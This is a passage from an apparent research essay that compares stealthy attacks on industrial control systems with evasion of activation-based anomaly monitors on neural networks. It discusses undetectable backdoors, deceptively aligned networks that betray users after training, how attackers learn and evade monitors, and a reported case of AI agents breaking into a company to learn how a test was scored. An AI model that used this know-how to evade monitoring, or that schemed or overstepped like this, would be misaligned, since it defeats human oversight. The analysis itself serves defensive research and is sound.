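Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks. The proof uses a function whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. The backdoored circuit reverses the function's output only on the trigger, and indistinguishability obfuscation, a form of encryption for programs, hides the change. A defender limited to polynomial time can do only negligibly better than guessing, even when given the complete circuit and the trigger.

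This is the closest known equivalent of a stealth theorem for networks, and it covers explanation-based monitors that run in polynomial time. An undetectable attack on a plant, by contrast, evades even a monitor with unlimited computing power, because the readings do not contain the information needed to detect it. The circuit does contain that information, and a defender with unlimited time or the secret key could use it.

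The saboteur must also be able to write the function directly. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers a weaker saboteur who can affect the network only through the labels of poisoned training examples. To install a trigger rule this way, training must learn the rule from the examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples could recover it by repeating the training. A rule that is too hard to learn cannot be installed this way.

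Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agree with this. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the rule depended on one secret position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the rule was as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem. The theorem assumes that the poisoned examples come from the same distribution as the later inputs. It also assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggers, which a monitor facing its first attack would not have.

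### Defences that examine the mechanism

Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if it uses the way the function computes its answer. Their example is a decision tree, which asks yes-or-no questions about the bits of the input until it reaches an answer. If each question concerns a different bit, only one random input in $2^k$ reaches a given answer $k$ questions deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must therefore lie very deep in either the original tree or the backdoored one. A random input rarely goes that deep in the original tree, because a tree of limited size has few answers at that depth and random inputs rarely reach each one.

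The defender only has to count the questions the tree asks. For trees with up to 1,000 endpoints and a 1 per cent chance of failure, raising an alarm at 17 or more is enough if η is below 10⁻¹⁰. Counting them takes no longer than running the tree once, but the proof requires all inputs to be equally likely.

Other functions are harder to protect, because a saboteur can write the same function in a form that hides the mechanism. The mathematician Thomas Read found an example. Let the original formula be "$x_3$ and $x_4$", and write "and" as multiplication and "or" as $\vee$. The backdoored formula is

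$$\big((x_1 \vee x_4x_2)\,x_2 \vee x_4x_3\big)\,x_3 \;=\; x_1x_2x_3 \vee x_3x_4$$

It differs from the original on only one input, where the first three bits are 1 and the last is 0. Read's pattern extends to any number of bits $n$. In the left form, every "and" and "or" receives each combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time on random data, so a monitor that checks individual steps for rare combinations finds nothing unusual on the trigger. The right form contains the extra term $x_1x_2\cdots x_{n-1}$, which is true on the trigger but on only one in $2^{n-1}$ random inputs, or about one in a trillion with 41 bits.

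A monitor could catch this backdoor by first rewriting the formula. The example supports ARC's view that a good explanation can reveal what local statistics miss. It also shows that a monitor with direct access to every intermediate value can still miss a backdoor when the saboteur chooses how the network computes its answer.

### A network with aims of its own

The third adversary is a network that behaves well during training because good behaviour serves some other aim, and misbehaves once it detects that training is over. AI safety researchers call this deceptive alignment or scheming. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* treats such a network as the backdoored function, a fully cooperative network as the original function, and a sign that training has ended as the trigger. In this analogy, the training process takes the attacker's place.

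Control theory has no clear counterpart to a network that is itself the attacker, because a plant such as a pump or a power line does not choose when to fail. The stealth theorems assume an attacker who knows the plant and sends signals into it from outside. When the network is the attacker, there are no such signals, and it may not know its own weights or the monitor. It produces all the activations that the monitor reads, but the theorems don't address whether it can shape them to suit its aims, so that has to be tested empirically.

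The condition on η is plausible in this case. Assuming that the amount of training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a network with η large compared with 1/VC would misbehave often enough during training for the behaviour to be removed. If the condition holds, the theorem suggests that defence is possible in principle.

The trigger, however, depends on how the network detects whether it is still in training, so it is not random. A defender who retrained the network many times and took a vote might produce many networks with the same hidden aim and trigger. They would all agree with the suspect network, so the vote would not expose it. ARC therefore suspects that the voting strategy exploits a flaw in the analogy. Christiano and colleagues see somewhat more promise in averaging over functions close to the given one, which works almost as well in the game. But a preference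 for simpler or more general functions might favour a scheming network.

The defender can also observe the whole training process, an advantage that the game leaves out. ARC proposes variants that reflect this, such as one that gives the defender a record of the attacker's computation. It also suggests letting the attacker choose the trigger, as long as the trigger meets a condition that takes a lot of computation to check.

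A mechanistic defence might transfer better than retraining, since it could look for the step at which the network concludes that training is over. Matolcsi doubts that this step would count as anomalous. He argues that a schemer always does whatever helps it gain power in the long run, so it betrays its users for the same reason it behaved well before. It may also have committed small, unnoticed acts of subversion during training, so open betrayal would not be entirely new.

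In ARC's original proposal, Christiano considers a case that bears on this objection. A network predicts videos but aims to maximise the number of paperclips in the world. During training, it concludes that it must predict accurately to survive. After deployment, it gives false answers to help a robot rebellion. Its aim is the same throughout, but Christiano hopes that different mechanisms explain the *variation* in its answers.

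A simple model makes the idea clearer. Let $b(x)$ be the answer that the network's beliefs support, $c(x)$ the answer that best serves its hidden aim when it deceives, and $h(x)$ a switch that equals 1 when the network decides to be honest and 0 otherwise:

$$f(x) = h(x)\,b(x) + \big(1-h(x)\big)\,c(x)$$

On the trusted set $h$ is always 1, so $b$ accounts for all the variation in the answers. At the moment of betrayal $h$ becomes 0, and the answer follows $c$ instead. The hidden aim influences both cases, but it never changes, so it cannot explain why one answer differs from another. A monitor that measures how much of the new answer is due to $b$ would raise an alarm.

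The reply works only if the explanation separates the switch from the beliefs. If the explanation instead contained the single step "the network gives whichever answer best serves its aim", that step would be true before and after the betrayal, and Matolcsi's objection would succeed. Xu's answer to the case of the AI that waits until day 50 depends on the same requirement and causes the same problem with false alarms. If the network had already deceived its users on some trusted inputs, $h$ would not be constant on the trusted inputs, and ARC's rule could reliably exclude the deception only if the deception accounted for no more than ε of the trusted behaviour.

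If the monitor caught a betrayal, Christiano would shut the system down and retrain it on the input that set off the alarm. He concedes that this may be inadequate if even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or if nobody can work out the right answer to that input.

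## Whether the attacker needs to know the explanation

Someone who downloads an open model knows every weight but may know nothing about the monitor that an operator has attached to it. Three kinds of knowledge are worth keeping apart:

- knowledge of the system, meaning the plant's equations or the network's weights
- knowledge of the detector's design, meaning the type of test on a plant, or the explanation and the scoring rule on a network
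- knowledge of the detector's current settings, such as the alarm threshold, the tolerance ε or the running total of a CUSUM test

On a plant, an attacker can often do without the second and third kinds. On a network, the second kind matters much more.

### What each attack on a plant requires

*A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) compares the standard attacks on a plant by the resources they require, and divides the attacker's prior knowledge into knowledge of the plant, the controller and the detector.

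| Attack | Prior knowledge | Signals overheard | Signals altered or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropping | None | Commands or readings | None |
| Denial of service | None | None | Blocks commands or readings |
| Replay | None for the replay itself | The signals to be replayed | The same signals, plus some physical way of doing harm |
| Zero-dynamics | The plant, exactly | None | Commands |
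| Bias injection | The lasting effect of a constant bias on the plant and on the residual | None | Some commands and readings |
| Covert | Plant, controller and detector | Commands and readings | All commands and readings |

Teixeira and colleagues describe the covert attacker as having complete knowledge, but the attacker uses only the plant model to subtract the attack's effects from the readings.

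A zero-dynamics attacker needs no information about the detector, because the detector receives only commands and readings. If the attack leaves the readings unchanged, the controller sends the same commands as before. The detector's inputs and residual are therefore unchanged, whatever test the operator runs.

Bias injection does depend on the detector, because the largest bias that stays hidden is proportional to the alarm threshold. An attacker who underestimates the threshold does less harm than they could, and one who overestimates it sets off the alarm. Teixeira and colleagues also prove that the lasting harm is bounded if and only if every bias that leaves the residual unchanged also leaves the plant's state unchanged. The earlier algebra for networks gave the same condition, since a hidden change exists there unless everything that drives the behaviour also changes the score.

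### Stealth against every detector

On a noisy plant, the attacker doesn't have to leave the readings exactly as they were. It is enough to keep their statistics close to normal. Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $f$ is the probability density of the normal readings and $\tilde f$ that of the attacked ones, the divergence is

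$$D(\tilde f \,\|\, f) = \int \tilde f(t)\,\log\frac{\tilde f(t)}{f(t)}\,dt$$

The logarithm compares how likely a reading $t$ is under attack with how likely it is normally, and the integral averages this over attacked readings. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

Here, κ limits how much divergence the attack adds per time step in the long run, whereas Khazraei and colleagues used κ to limit the gap between alarm probabilities. Bai and colleagues prove that for any detector that catches the attack with at least some fixed probability, the false-alarm probability cannot shrink faster than about $e^{-\kappa k}$ as the number of steps $k$ grows. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know which detector the operator has chosen.

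For a numerical example, suppose there is one sensor, and that its residual on a healthy plant is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The attack adds independent Gaussian noise that raises the variance to $v$. The divergence per step is then

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(v - 1 - \ln v)$$

With κ = 0.01, $v$ can be at most about 1.21, so the attacker can increase the variance by up to about 21 per cent. The best test in this case compares the sum of the squared residuals with a threshold. At a false-alarm probability of 1 per cent, the test's chance of catching the attack depends on how many residuals it uses.

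| Residuals in the test | Probability of catching the attack |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 100 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 98% |

No detector that reads the same residuals can do better. But with one reading per second, the operator would very probably catch the attack within 17 minutes. To stay hidden indefinitely, the attack must meet Khazraei and colleagues' stricter bound on the total divergence.

Bai and colleagues also derive a limit on the harm, which they measure as the error in the operator's prediction of the sensor reading. With one sensor, the mean squared error can rise by at most $v-1$ times the normal variance of the residual, or 21 per cent of that variance in the example. If the divergence is zero, $v$ is 1 and the attack does no harm. For small $\kappa$, $v-1$ is about $2\sqrt{\kappa}$, so cutting the divergence to a hundredth of its value cuts the maximum harm only to about a tenth.

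This seems to contradict Khazraei and colleagues, who found attacks that do unlimited damage and leave almost no evidence. But their attacker forges the readings, whereas Bai and colleagues' attacker can only replace the commands. Because the readings in the latter setting are not forged, harm that affects them has to leave evidence in them. Bai and colleagues also assume that the plant has no invariant zeros, which rules out the hidden motion of a zero-dynamics attack.

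To do the most harm, this attacker needs to know the plant's equations, the noise levels and the commands the controller would normally send. Bai and colleagues prove that also knowing the plant's current state doesn't increase the maximum harm if the plant's commands can produce any desired pattern of readings.

### The same result in a network

A monitor that reads activations from memory also has honest readings, so the limit on harm has a counterpart in networks. (The inferences in the next few paragraphs are the author's own.) The network computes its output from its activations, and processing a signal can never increase the divergence between two distributions. Therefore

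$$D(\text{outputs under attack} \,\|\, \text{normal outputs}) \;\le\; D(\text{activations under attack} \,\|\, \text{normal activations})$$

If the attacker's inputs produced activations with exactly the same distribution as normal inputs do, the outputs would also have the same distribution, and harmful outputs would be no more common than usual.

An attacker can cause many more harmful outputs while keeping the divergence small. If one normal input in a million leads to a harmful output, an attacker with a divergence of 0.01 per input could raise that rate to about 1.6 in a thousand. The average divergence stays low because most of the attacker's inputs are ordinary. But each harmful input produces activations of a kind that appears on only one normal input in a million, so a monitor that scores inputs one at a time could still flag it.

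This reasoning applies to a monitor that uses all the information in the activations. Nobody can estimate the full joint distribution of thousands of activations from a realistic trusted set, so a practical monitor reduces them to a summary, such as a distance from the average. The divergence between the summaries of good and bad inputs can be zero even when their activations differ completely. In the earlier example with three activations of +1 or −1, all good and bad inputs had the same Mahalanobis distance.

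Knowing the detector therefore helps an attacker more in a network than in a plant. Every detector on a plant works from the same commands and readings, so an attacker who keeps those normal evades all of them and does the harm in parts of the plant that the sensors don't measure. In a network, the corresponding signals are all the activations, and an attacker who keeps those normal can't change the output. The attacker has to find something that affects the output but that this particular monitor leaves out. Knowing the explanation helps a great deal with this, more than knowing the threshold does.

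A network's weights do not determine which explanation the operator uses. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* notes that there is no generally accepted formal definition of an anomalous mechanism. Two monitors built for the same network and the same trusted set might therefore disagree about an input. On a linear plant with Gaussian noise, by contrast, the correct model determines the standard residual, which contains all the evidence of an attack in the readings. An attacker with the weights might still construct an explanation similar to the operator's, especially if ARC finds an efficient way to produce explanations. Whether secrecy would then help is a separate question.

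One way to harm a network's user while keeping every activation normal is to feed the network inputs that look ordinary but misrepresent the world. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) studies this for agents trained by reinforcement learning, which means they learn from rewards. The attacker falsifies what the agent observes and must keep the agent's whole history of observations and actions within a fixed divergence of normal.

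A one-step task illustrates the disadvantage of staying hidden. The world is in state 1 with probability 1/3 and in state 2 with probability 2/3. The agent observes the state, picks one of two actions, and earns an average reward of 1.

- An attacker who doesn't care about detection always reports the wrong state, which reduces the average reward to 0. But the agent now observes state 1 two thirds of the time instead of one third, and this gives the attack away.
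- A perfectly hidden attacker always misreports state 1 but misreports state 2 only half the time. The agent then observes each state as often as it should. Its average reward is 1/6, so the attacker gives up some of the harm in exchange for being undetectable.

No detector that uses only the agent's observations and actions can catch the second attacker, and adding activations computed from that same history would not help. In more complex simulated tasks, Franzmeyer and colleagues found that attacks designed under this constraint were much harder for both automated detectors and people to detect than earlier attacks.

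### Attackers with an imperfect model

Franzmeyer and colleagues' attacker learns from samples of the environment, without the equations that govern it. An eavesdropper who records a physical plant's commands and readings can similarly fit a model to them using system identification, as engineers routinely do. But the recordings only show how the plant responded to the commands it received. A controller that holds a plant steady sends commands that vary little, so a model fitted to ordinary operation may be poor outside the usual conditions.

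Errors in the attacker's model show up in the residual. In the made-up plant with $p$ and $q$, an attacker with a perfect model can cancel the effect of the hidden quantity $q$ on the reading $p$, so $q$ grows by 20 per cent a step without setting off an alarm. If the model has the correct structure but uses 0.5 in the equation for $q$ where the true value is 0.51, the cancellation is slightly off, and the reading grows with $q$, at about 2 per cent of the size of $q$. When $q$ reaches 91, the reading is about 1.9, far above sensor noise of a tenth of a degree. If a reading of 0.3 is enough for an alarm, the attacker is discovered when $q$ is around 15.

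The trace in the residual is roughly proportional to the size of the attack multiplied by the error in the model. A rough model may therefore be good enough for an attacker who needs only a small effect. The rule also applies to someone who attacks a network without having its weights and works from a similar network instead. Let $J$ describe how the real score responds to small changes in the input, and $J'$ how the attacker believes it responds. A change $d$ chosen so that $J'd = 0$ moves the real score by

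$$Jd = (J - J')\,d$$

which is small only if the two networks' scores respond similarly in the direction of $d$.

Teixeira and colleagues tested attacks on a laboratory plant with four connected water tanks. The water flow is nonlinear, so a linear model is accurate only near the usual water levels. A zero-dynamics attack began about 30 seconds into the experiment and raised the residual slightly. At about 55 seconds one tank ran dry, and a pump reached its limit shortly afterwards. The linear model no longer applied, and the residual rose steeply through the threshold. The alarm was correct but came too late to prevent the tank from emptying.

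The other attacks required less knowledge. In one experiment, the attacker emptied a tank while replaying old readings from a single sensor. They needed to know only which sensors this would affect, and the residual stayed below the threshold. A bias injection made a tank overflow after about two and a half minutes, also without an alarm. Teixeira and colleagues also show that a zero-dynamics attacker may need a model of only one part of the plant, as long as the attack doesn't affect the sensors or the other parts. This kind of isolation seems harder to achieve in a neural network, because its layers are usually densely connected.

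Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) found in *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* that a monitor's verdicts on a language model's activations can by themselves reveal information about what the monitor detects. An attacker who starts without knowing the detector's design may therefore learn about it while the detector is in use.

### Attacks that ignore the monitor

The least informed attacker doesn't take the monitor into account. EleutherAI describes adversarial images as "relatively easy" to detect with off-the-shelf techniques, but the detection scores behind that description are modest. On a standard image classifier, a detector using the Mahalanobis distance on activations scored about 0.8, depending on the layer, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. That detector failed on the hardened classifier. A detector based on attribution, which estimates how much each part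 of the network contributes to the answer, did only slightly better than chance there.

EleutherAI did not test images designed to fool both the network and the detector. The detector's score of 0.8 is therefore probably an upper limit on how well it would do against adaptive attackers, as with the results for simple attacks in Urbina and colleagues' experiments on water acidity.

Johnston and colleagues' language-model experiments had no attacker, and the results varied widely between tasks. The table gives the average score over their detectors, with the best detector's score in brackets, for four tasks on which both models had learned to follow the faulty rule.

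| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 (1.00) | 0.93 (1.00) |
| Squaring | 0.96 (0.98) | 0.97 (1.00) |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |

The best detectors were nearly perfect on arithmetic. They worked well for Mistral on the population questions but hardly at all for Llama. Those questions were an unusually severe test, because the correct answers were nearly all "true" in the easy trusted examples and nearly all "false" in the hard ones. Detection was poor for both models on the sentiment task, even though it had no such extreme shift.

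Some of the poor results came from three other tasks on which Llama had not properly learned the faulty rule, so there was little to detect. However, EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* concludes that Llama still behaved anomalously where the detectors failed, so models could develop important anomalous behaviour without these methods reliably detecting it. The team then gave the work a lower priority. Its attribution-based methods, which come somewhat closer to examining mechanisms, had not consistently outperformed simpler ones that use only activations.

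The choice of names also affected detection. In an earlier version of the test, every normal prompt used the name Alice and every anomalous prompt used Bob, and a simple detector averaged 0.95. When the researchers used a wider range of names, with different names in the trusted and test sets, detection got worse on many tasks. Johnston and colleagues think this supports their suspicion that the names had helped detectors identify the anomalous prompts. Nobody designed this change to evade the detectors, but it still weakened them, so an attacker who knows nothing about a monitor may sometimes evade it by luck.

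There is also some evidence that an attacker wouldn't need to know which of these detectors an operator had chosen. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's performance had a correlation of 0.97 with that of a detector that compares each input with its nearest trusted neighbours, and 0.99 with that of a detector that counts features never active on the trusted set. Johnston and colleagues suggest that most detectors based on activations draw the same distinctions. If so, an input that evades one might well evade the others, although the correlations concern overall performance and nobody checked individual inputs. The Mahalanobis detector's correlation with an attribution-based detector was only 0.60, and in some cases attribution did modestly better than chance where activations gave no signal. A monitor that used a full explanation would probably have even less in common with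 a distance measure, so an attack prepared against the distance measure would be less likely to work on it.

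## Whether keeping the monitor secret or changing it helps

An operator might hide which explanation the monitor uses, because an attacker on the neural network gains a lot by knowing it. Cryptographers have long distrusted defences that depend on keeping a design secret. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs stated that a system should remain secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except a key. An operator can replace a stolen key quickly, but may need years to replace a design.

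An operator can hide a monitor's design, so that the attacker doesn't know how it works. The operator can also choose one of the monitor's settings at random and hide that choice. Unlike a hidden design, the hidden choice works like a cryptographic key, because the attacker may know the design and every possible setting but not which setting the operator has drawn.

### Hidden quantities that an attacker can calculate

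Some quantities inside a control system look secret because the operator never sends them over the network. One is the running total of a CUSUM test, which Murguia and Ruths assumed their attacker knew. Another is the internal state of the controller. Umsonst and Sandberg (2020), in *On the confidentiality of controller states under sensor attacks*, asked whether an attacker could work out that state from the sensor readings alone. Their attacker knows the models of the plant and the controller but doesn't see the commands or the starting state. The controller's state $x^c$ follows

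$$x^c_{k+1} = A_c\,x^c_k + B_c\,y_k$$

The attacker can run a copy of the controller on the same readings $y_k$. The readings affect the copy and the original equally, so the error $e_k$ between them follows $e_{k+1} = A_c\,e_k$. If $A_c$ is 0.5 and the copy starts with an error of 8, the error falls to 4, 2, 1 and so on, dropping below 0.01 after ten steps. If $A_c$ is 1.5, the error grows and copying fails. Umsonst and Sandberg prove that the best estimator can drive the error to zero if and only if no eigenvalue of $A_c$ exceeds 1 in magnitude.

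In many designs, the detector computes its residual from an estimate that is also the controller's state. An attacker who has recovered that state can recover the CUSUM total. They start their own total at the alarm threshold, which the real total cannot exceed without an alarm, and update it with the same residuals. The real total can never exceed this copy, so when the copy reaches zero, the real total must also be zero, and the two are equal from then on.

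An operator could prevent the attacker's perfect estimate by using an unstable controller, but Umsonst and Sandberg advise against this unless the plant needs one anyway, because an unstable controller's output grows without limit if the feedback loop breaks. They propose adding random noise to the controller instead. The attacker may know the statistics of the noise but not its values, so the attacker's estimate always has some error. The noise also makes the plant fluctuate more, so the operator has to decide how much fluctuation to accept.

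Nonlinearity does not reliably hide the state either. Chong (2022), in *Controller confidentiality for nonlinear systems under sensor attacks*, shows that an attacker with access only to the sensors can often estimate the state accurately. If passive listening is not enough, the attacker can under certain conditions disturb the sensors periodically and stay stealthy by keeping the disturbances short.

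Similarly, if a network monitor makes no random choices, anyone with the weights and the monitor's design can calculate its score for any input.

### Random alarm thresholds

An alarm threshold is harder to infer, because it doesn't affect the readings or the commands. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2021) models the choice of threshold as a game. At the start of each period, the operator draws a threshold at random from a fixed list. The attacker can forge every reading and knows the plant, the detector and the list, but not the draw. The attacker gains nothing from an attack that sets off the alarm. The operator loses from false alarms and from any harm, and knows only how likely the attacker is to have each possible aim.

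Suppose an attack small enough for a strict threshold does 1 unit of harm, and one that only a lax threshold would miss does 3. If the operator draws the lax threshold a third of the time, the large attack succeeds a third of the time and also does 1 unit of harm on average. The attacker gains nothing by being bolder. With more thresholds, let $I_j$ be the most harm an attack can do under threshold $j$, and let $i$ be the strictest threshold in use. When the operator knows the attacker's goal, the solution is

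$$\Pr(\text{threshold } j \text{ or a laxer one}) = \frac{I_i}{I_j}$$

so that an attack designed for any threshold in use does $I_i$ of harm on average.

Umsonst and colleagues calculated the probabilities for a model of four connected water tanks, with a chi-squared test that runs twice a second. The thresholds and times below follow from their settings.

| Average time between false alarms | Threshold | Probability if all tanks are equally likely targets | Probability if two tanks are the main targets |
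|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 4.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 seconds | 9.2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 8 minutes | 13.8 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 83 minutes | 18.4 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 14 hours | 23.0 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 6 days | 27.6 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

In the last column, the average harm is the same as if the operator always used the threshold of 9.2, but the false-alarm rate falls from one check in 100 to about one in 285. This improvement would remain even if the whole table were published.

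However, the gain is only in the average harm. A third of the time, an attacker who gambles on the laxest threshold does three times the harm that a fixed threshold of 9.2 would have allowed. That may be unacceptable if a single success would be catastrophic. Changing thresholds also means reconfiguring the system, which can be expensive in a large plant. Umsonst and colleagues add that an attacker who first watches the pattern of switching might do better than their analysis suggests.

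The same calculation applies to an anomaly score. Suppose harm is proportional to the share of the behaviour due to tampering. If the operator sets the threshold at 0.1 four fifths of the time and at 0.5 the rest of the time, the average harm is no greater than a fixed threshold of 0.1 would allow. But if an attack leaves the score unchanged, no threshold will catch it.

### Changing the plant itself

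A covert attack on a plant leaves the residual unchanged in this way, because the attacker subtracts its effects from the readings. To detect this, the operator needs a secret about the plant itself. Weerakkody and Sinopoli (2017), in *Detecting Integrity Attacks on Control Systems using a Moving Target Approach*, propose attaching an extra system with its own sensors. Its state $\tilde x$ depends on the plant's state $x$ and the commands $u$:

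$$\tilde x_{k+1} = A_{1,k}\,\tilde x_k + A_{2,k}\,x_k + B_k\,u_k + \text{noise}$$

The matrices change at random at every step. The attacker may know how likely each value is, but not which values the operator is using. The extra system could be an electrical circuit with variable resistors, or could use something the plant already produces, such as waste heat.

The attacker can still read the extra sensors and try to deduce the secret. Suppose an extra sensor reports $g\,x_1$, where $g$ is a secret multiplier, and the attack has moved $x_1$ from 10 to 15. The attacker reads $15g$, divides by 15 and forges the expected $10g$. Now suppose the sensor reports $g\,x_1 + h\,x_2$, where $h$ is a second secret multiplier and $x_2$ is still 10. If the sensor reads 35, the multipliers might be 1 and 2, so that the operator expects 30, or 2 and 0.5, so that the operator expects 25. The attacker can't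 tell which reading to forge. If the multipliers stayed the same for several steps, the attacker could combine readings and solve for them, so the operator has to keep changing them.

Griffioen, Weerakkody and Sinopoli (2019), in *A Moving Target Defense for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems*, compare three versions of the idea.

| Version | What changes at random | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|
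| Hybrid | The plant itself, which switches among several modes | The plant may run less well |
| Extended | An added system connected to the plant | Extra equipment and sensors, but no loss of control performance |
| Nonlinear | The added system, plus a distortion of its sensors that is almost zero in normal operation and grows when the plant is disturbed | The extra equipment, with suitably nonlinear sensors |

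In the nonlinear version, the distortion causes the attack itself to obscure the secret parameters. In a simulation with four water tanks, the added system was a tub beneath them whose length and width kept changing. An attacker added 0.2 volts to the pump commands and tried to subtract the effect from the readings. The distortion reduced how much the attacker could learn about these parameters, and steeper distortions reduced it further.

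A pseudo-random number generator produces the changing values from a secret starting number, or seed. In *Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, Griffioen, Krogh and Sinopoli (2022) compare the seed to a cryptographic key and call the generator the "root of trust", the component on which the rest of the defence depends.

This defence makes readings harder to forge, so it adds nothing to a neural network monitor that reads activations directly from memory. The hybrid version loosely corresponds to an operator switching among several separately trained networks. An input that exploits one network might fail on another, but each network would need its own explanation.

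### Secret limits on activations

An early neural counterpart built the key into the network. *The Taboo Trap* (Shumailov, Mullins and colleagues, 2018) trained image classifiers to keep their activations within chosen limits on ordinary images. After training, any activation outside its limits raised an alarm. The limits served as the key and could differ between copies of a product. A manufacturer could sell one version to the public and another to industry, so that an attack developed on the public version might not work on the industrial one.

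They tried three sets of limits on a small network that reads handwritten digits, each with a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent. The table shows the share of adversarial images that each set detected.

| Attack | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, a cheap one-step attack | 94% | 97% | 98% |
| PGD, which uses several steps | 94% | 92% | 61% |
| DeepFool, the strongest of the three | 1% | 12% | 6% |

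None of these attacks used information about the monitor. DeepFool still evaded detection under a randomly chosen key about 94 per cent of the time, so hiding the key would have made almost no difference. Shumailov and colleagues intended the method for cheap devices facing attacks that take little computation, and it added no computation when the network ran. They argue that changing the key would defeat attackers who know the method, but they didn't test whether an attack designed for one key would fail on another.

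*Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019) describes a different kind of trap, in which the owner trains a deliberate weakness, called a trapdoor, into an image classifier and records the activations it causes. Attacks that search for a weakness should tend to find this one, and the monitor flags inputs whose activations resemble the recorded ones. The defense depends on attacks using the trapdoor, so an attacker who knew the recorded activations would have a reason to search for other weaknesses.

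### Drawing one monitor from several

Suppose the defender has $m$ monitors and draws one at random for each input. The attacker has an input that evades one of them and would evade each of the others with probability $c$. The attack then succeeds with probability

$$\frac{1}{m} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)c$$

With ten monitors, this probability is 0.1 if $c$ is 0 and 0.82 if $c$ is 0.8. Using 100 monitors reduces 0.82 only to 0.802, because the probability cannot fall below $c$. Reducing $c$ from 0.8 to 0.4 with ten monitors lowers it to 0.46. With more than a handful of monitors, variety therefore matters much more than secrecy.

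The correlated performance of Johnston and colleagues' detectors suggests that variety may be hard to achieve. The correlations are a reason not to assume that $c$ is low, though they don't give its value.

The defender could also run all ten monitors on every input, so the attacker would have nothing to guess. If the other nine fail independently, an input with $c = 0.8$ evades all nine with probability $0.8^9$, or about 0.13. If the same inputs evade all nine, the probability stays at 0.8. But running all ten takes ten times the computation and raises more false alarms, since monitors that each flag 1 per cent of ordinary inputs may together flag up to 10 per cent. Drawing one at random makes sense mainly when the defender can't accept the extra computation or false alarms.

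The benefit of a random draw also depends on what happens after an alarm. Suppose there are ten monitors, $c = 0$, and the attacker can retry freely. If the defender draws a new monitor each time, the attacker has a better than even chance of at least one success after seven attempts. If the defender keeps the same monitor, an attacker who has prepared an evasion for each of the ten succeeds by the tenth attempt. The benefit therefore depends heavily on Umsonst and colleagues' assumption that a detected attacker gets nothing. That assumption may be more realistic when the attacker is a network that its operators would shut down after one alarm than when the attacker is a stranger who can open another account.

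### How secrets are lost

Researchers publish their monitoring methods, and developers of open models publish the weights. Documents can also leak, as Umsonst and colleagues point out for detectors in industrial plants. The attacker who sabotaged a sewage system in Queensland in 2000 was an insider who already knew the system in detail.

Using a monitor can also reveal its design. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could try many inputs to work out the limits, and Keenan and colleagues found that an attacker can learn to evade a monitor from its verdicts alone. A defender can limit the number of attempts or withhold the verdicts, but blocking flagged outputs still reveals which ones the monitor flagged.

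The monitored system may look for this information. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 on OpenAI agents that broke into another company during a test, and said they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. A secret kept in a file that an agent can reach is therefore weak protection. A random draw made after the agent has acted, on a machine it cannot access, is safer because the secret doesn't exist when the agent chooses what to do. Similarly, because the trigger in the backdoor game was random, the saboteur couldn't choose the original function to suit the trigger.

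### Whether there are enough explanations to choose from

The operator of a distance-based monitor can easily create a secret key by drawing a random subset of thousands of activations. To create one for an explanation-based monitor, the operator needs several valid explanations of the same behaviour to choose from. ARC conjectures that every network has a compact explanation, but this doesn't establish how many there are or how much they differ.

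Thomas Read's backdoored formula had one form that hid the rare term and another that showed it. Monitors built on different explanations of the same behaviour can therefore miss different anomalies, at least for small formulas. Trained networks may or may not have similar alternative explanations.

If an explanation covers everything that drives the behaviour, it has no blind spot to hide, and the operator could publish it. Choosing among explanations at random helps only if they are incomplete and omit different things. For example, the lender's network from earlier sets the credit limit at $3x_1 + x_2$. One monitor measures $x_1 + x_2$ and misses an applicant who overstates income by one thousand and understates savings by one thousand. Another measures $x_1 + 2x_2$ and misses an applicant who overstates income by two thousand and understates savings by one thousand. Each monitor detects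 the false report that the other misses. Keeping the choice of monitor secret forces the applicant to guess, but if the lender runs both, every false report changes at least one score.

ARC hopes that building an explanation will take only about as much computation as training the network. Even then, building ten separately might take as much as ten training runs, and an operator might do better to use that computation to fill the gaps in a single explanation.

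## Whether active probing exposes a hidden anomaly

The operator of a monitor can deliberately disturb the system and check whether it responds normally, rather than wait for suspicious data. Control engineers use this active probing to expose replay attacks. Researchers have also begun to probe neural networks, but for a different reason.

### A random mark on the commands

In the abstract of a talk for CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar*, the control engineer Bruno Sinopoli compared replay attacks to a burglar feeding old footage to a guard's screen while emptying the room. The guard could expose the burglar by switching the lights off at random moments, because the old footage would stay bright.

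Mo and Sinopoli proposed the equivalent for a plant in 2009. The controller adds a small, secret random number to each command, which engineers now call a physical watermark. A healthy plant's readings respond to the current watermark, while replayed readings reflect only the watermarks added when the attacker recorded them.

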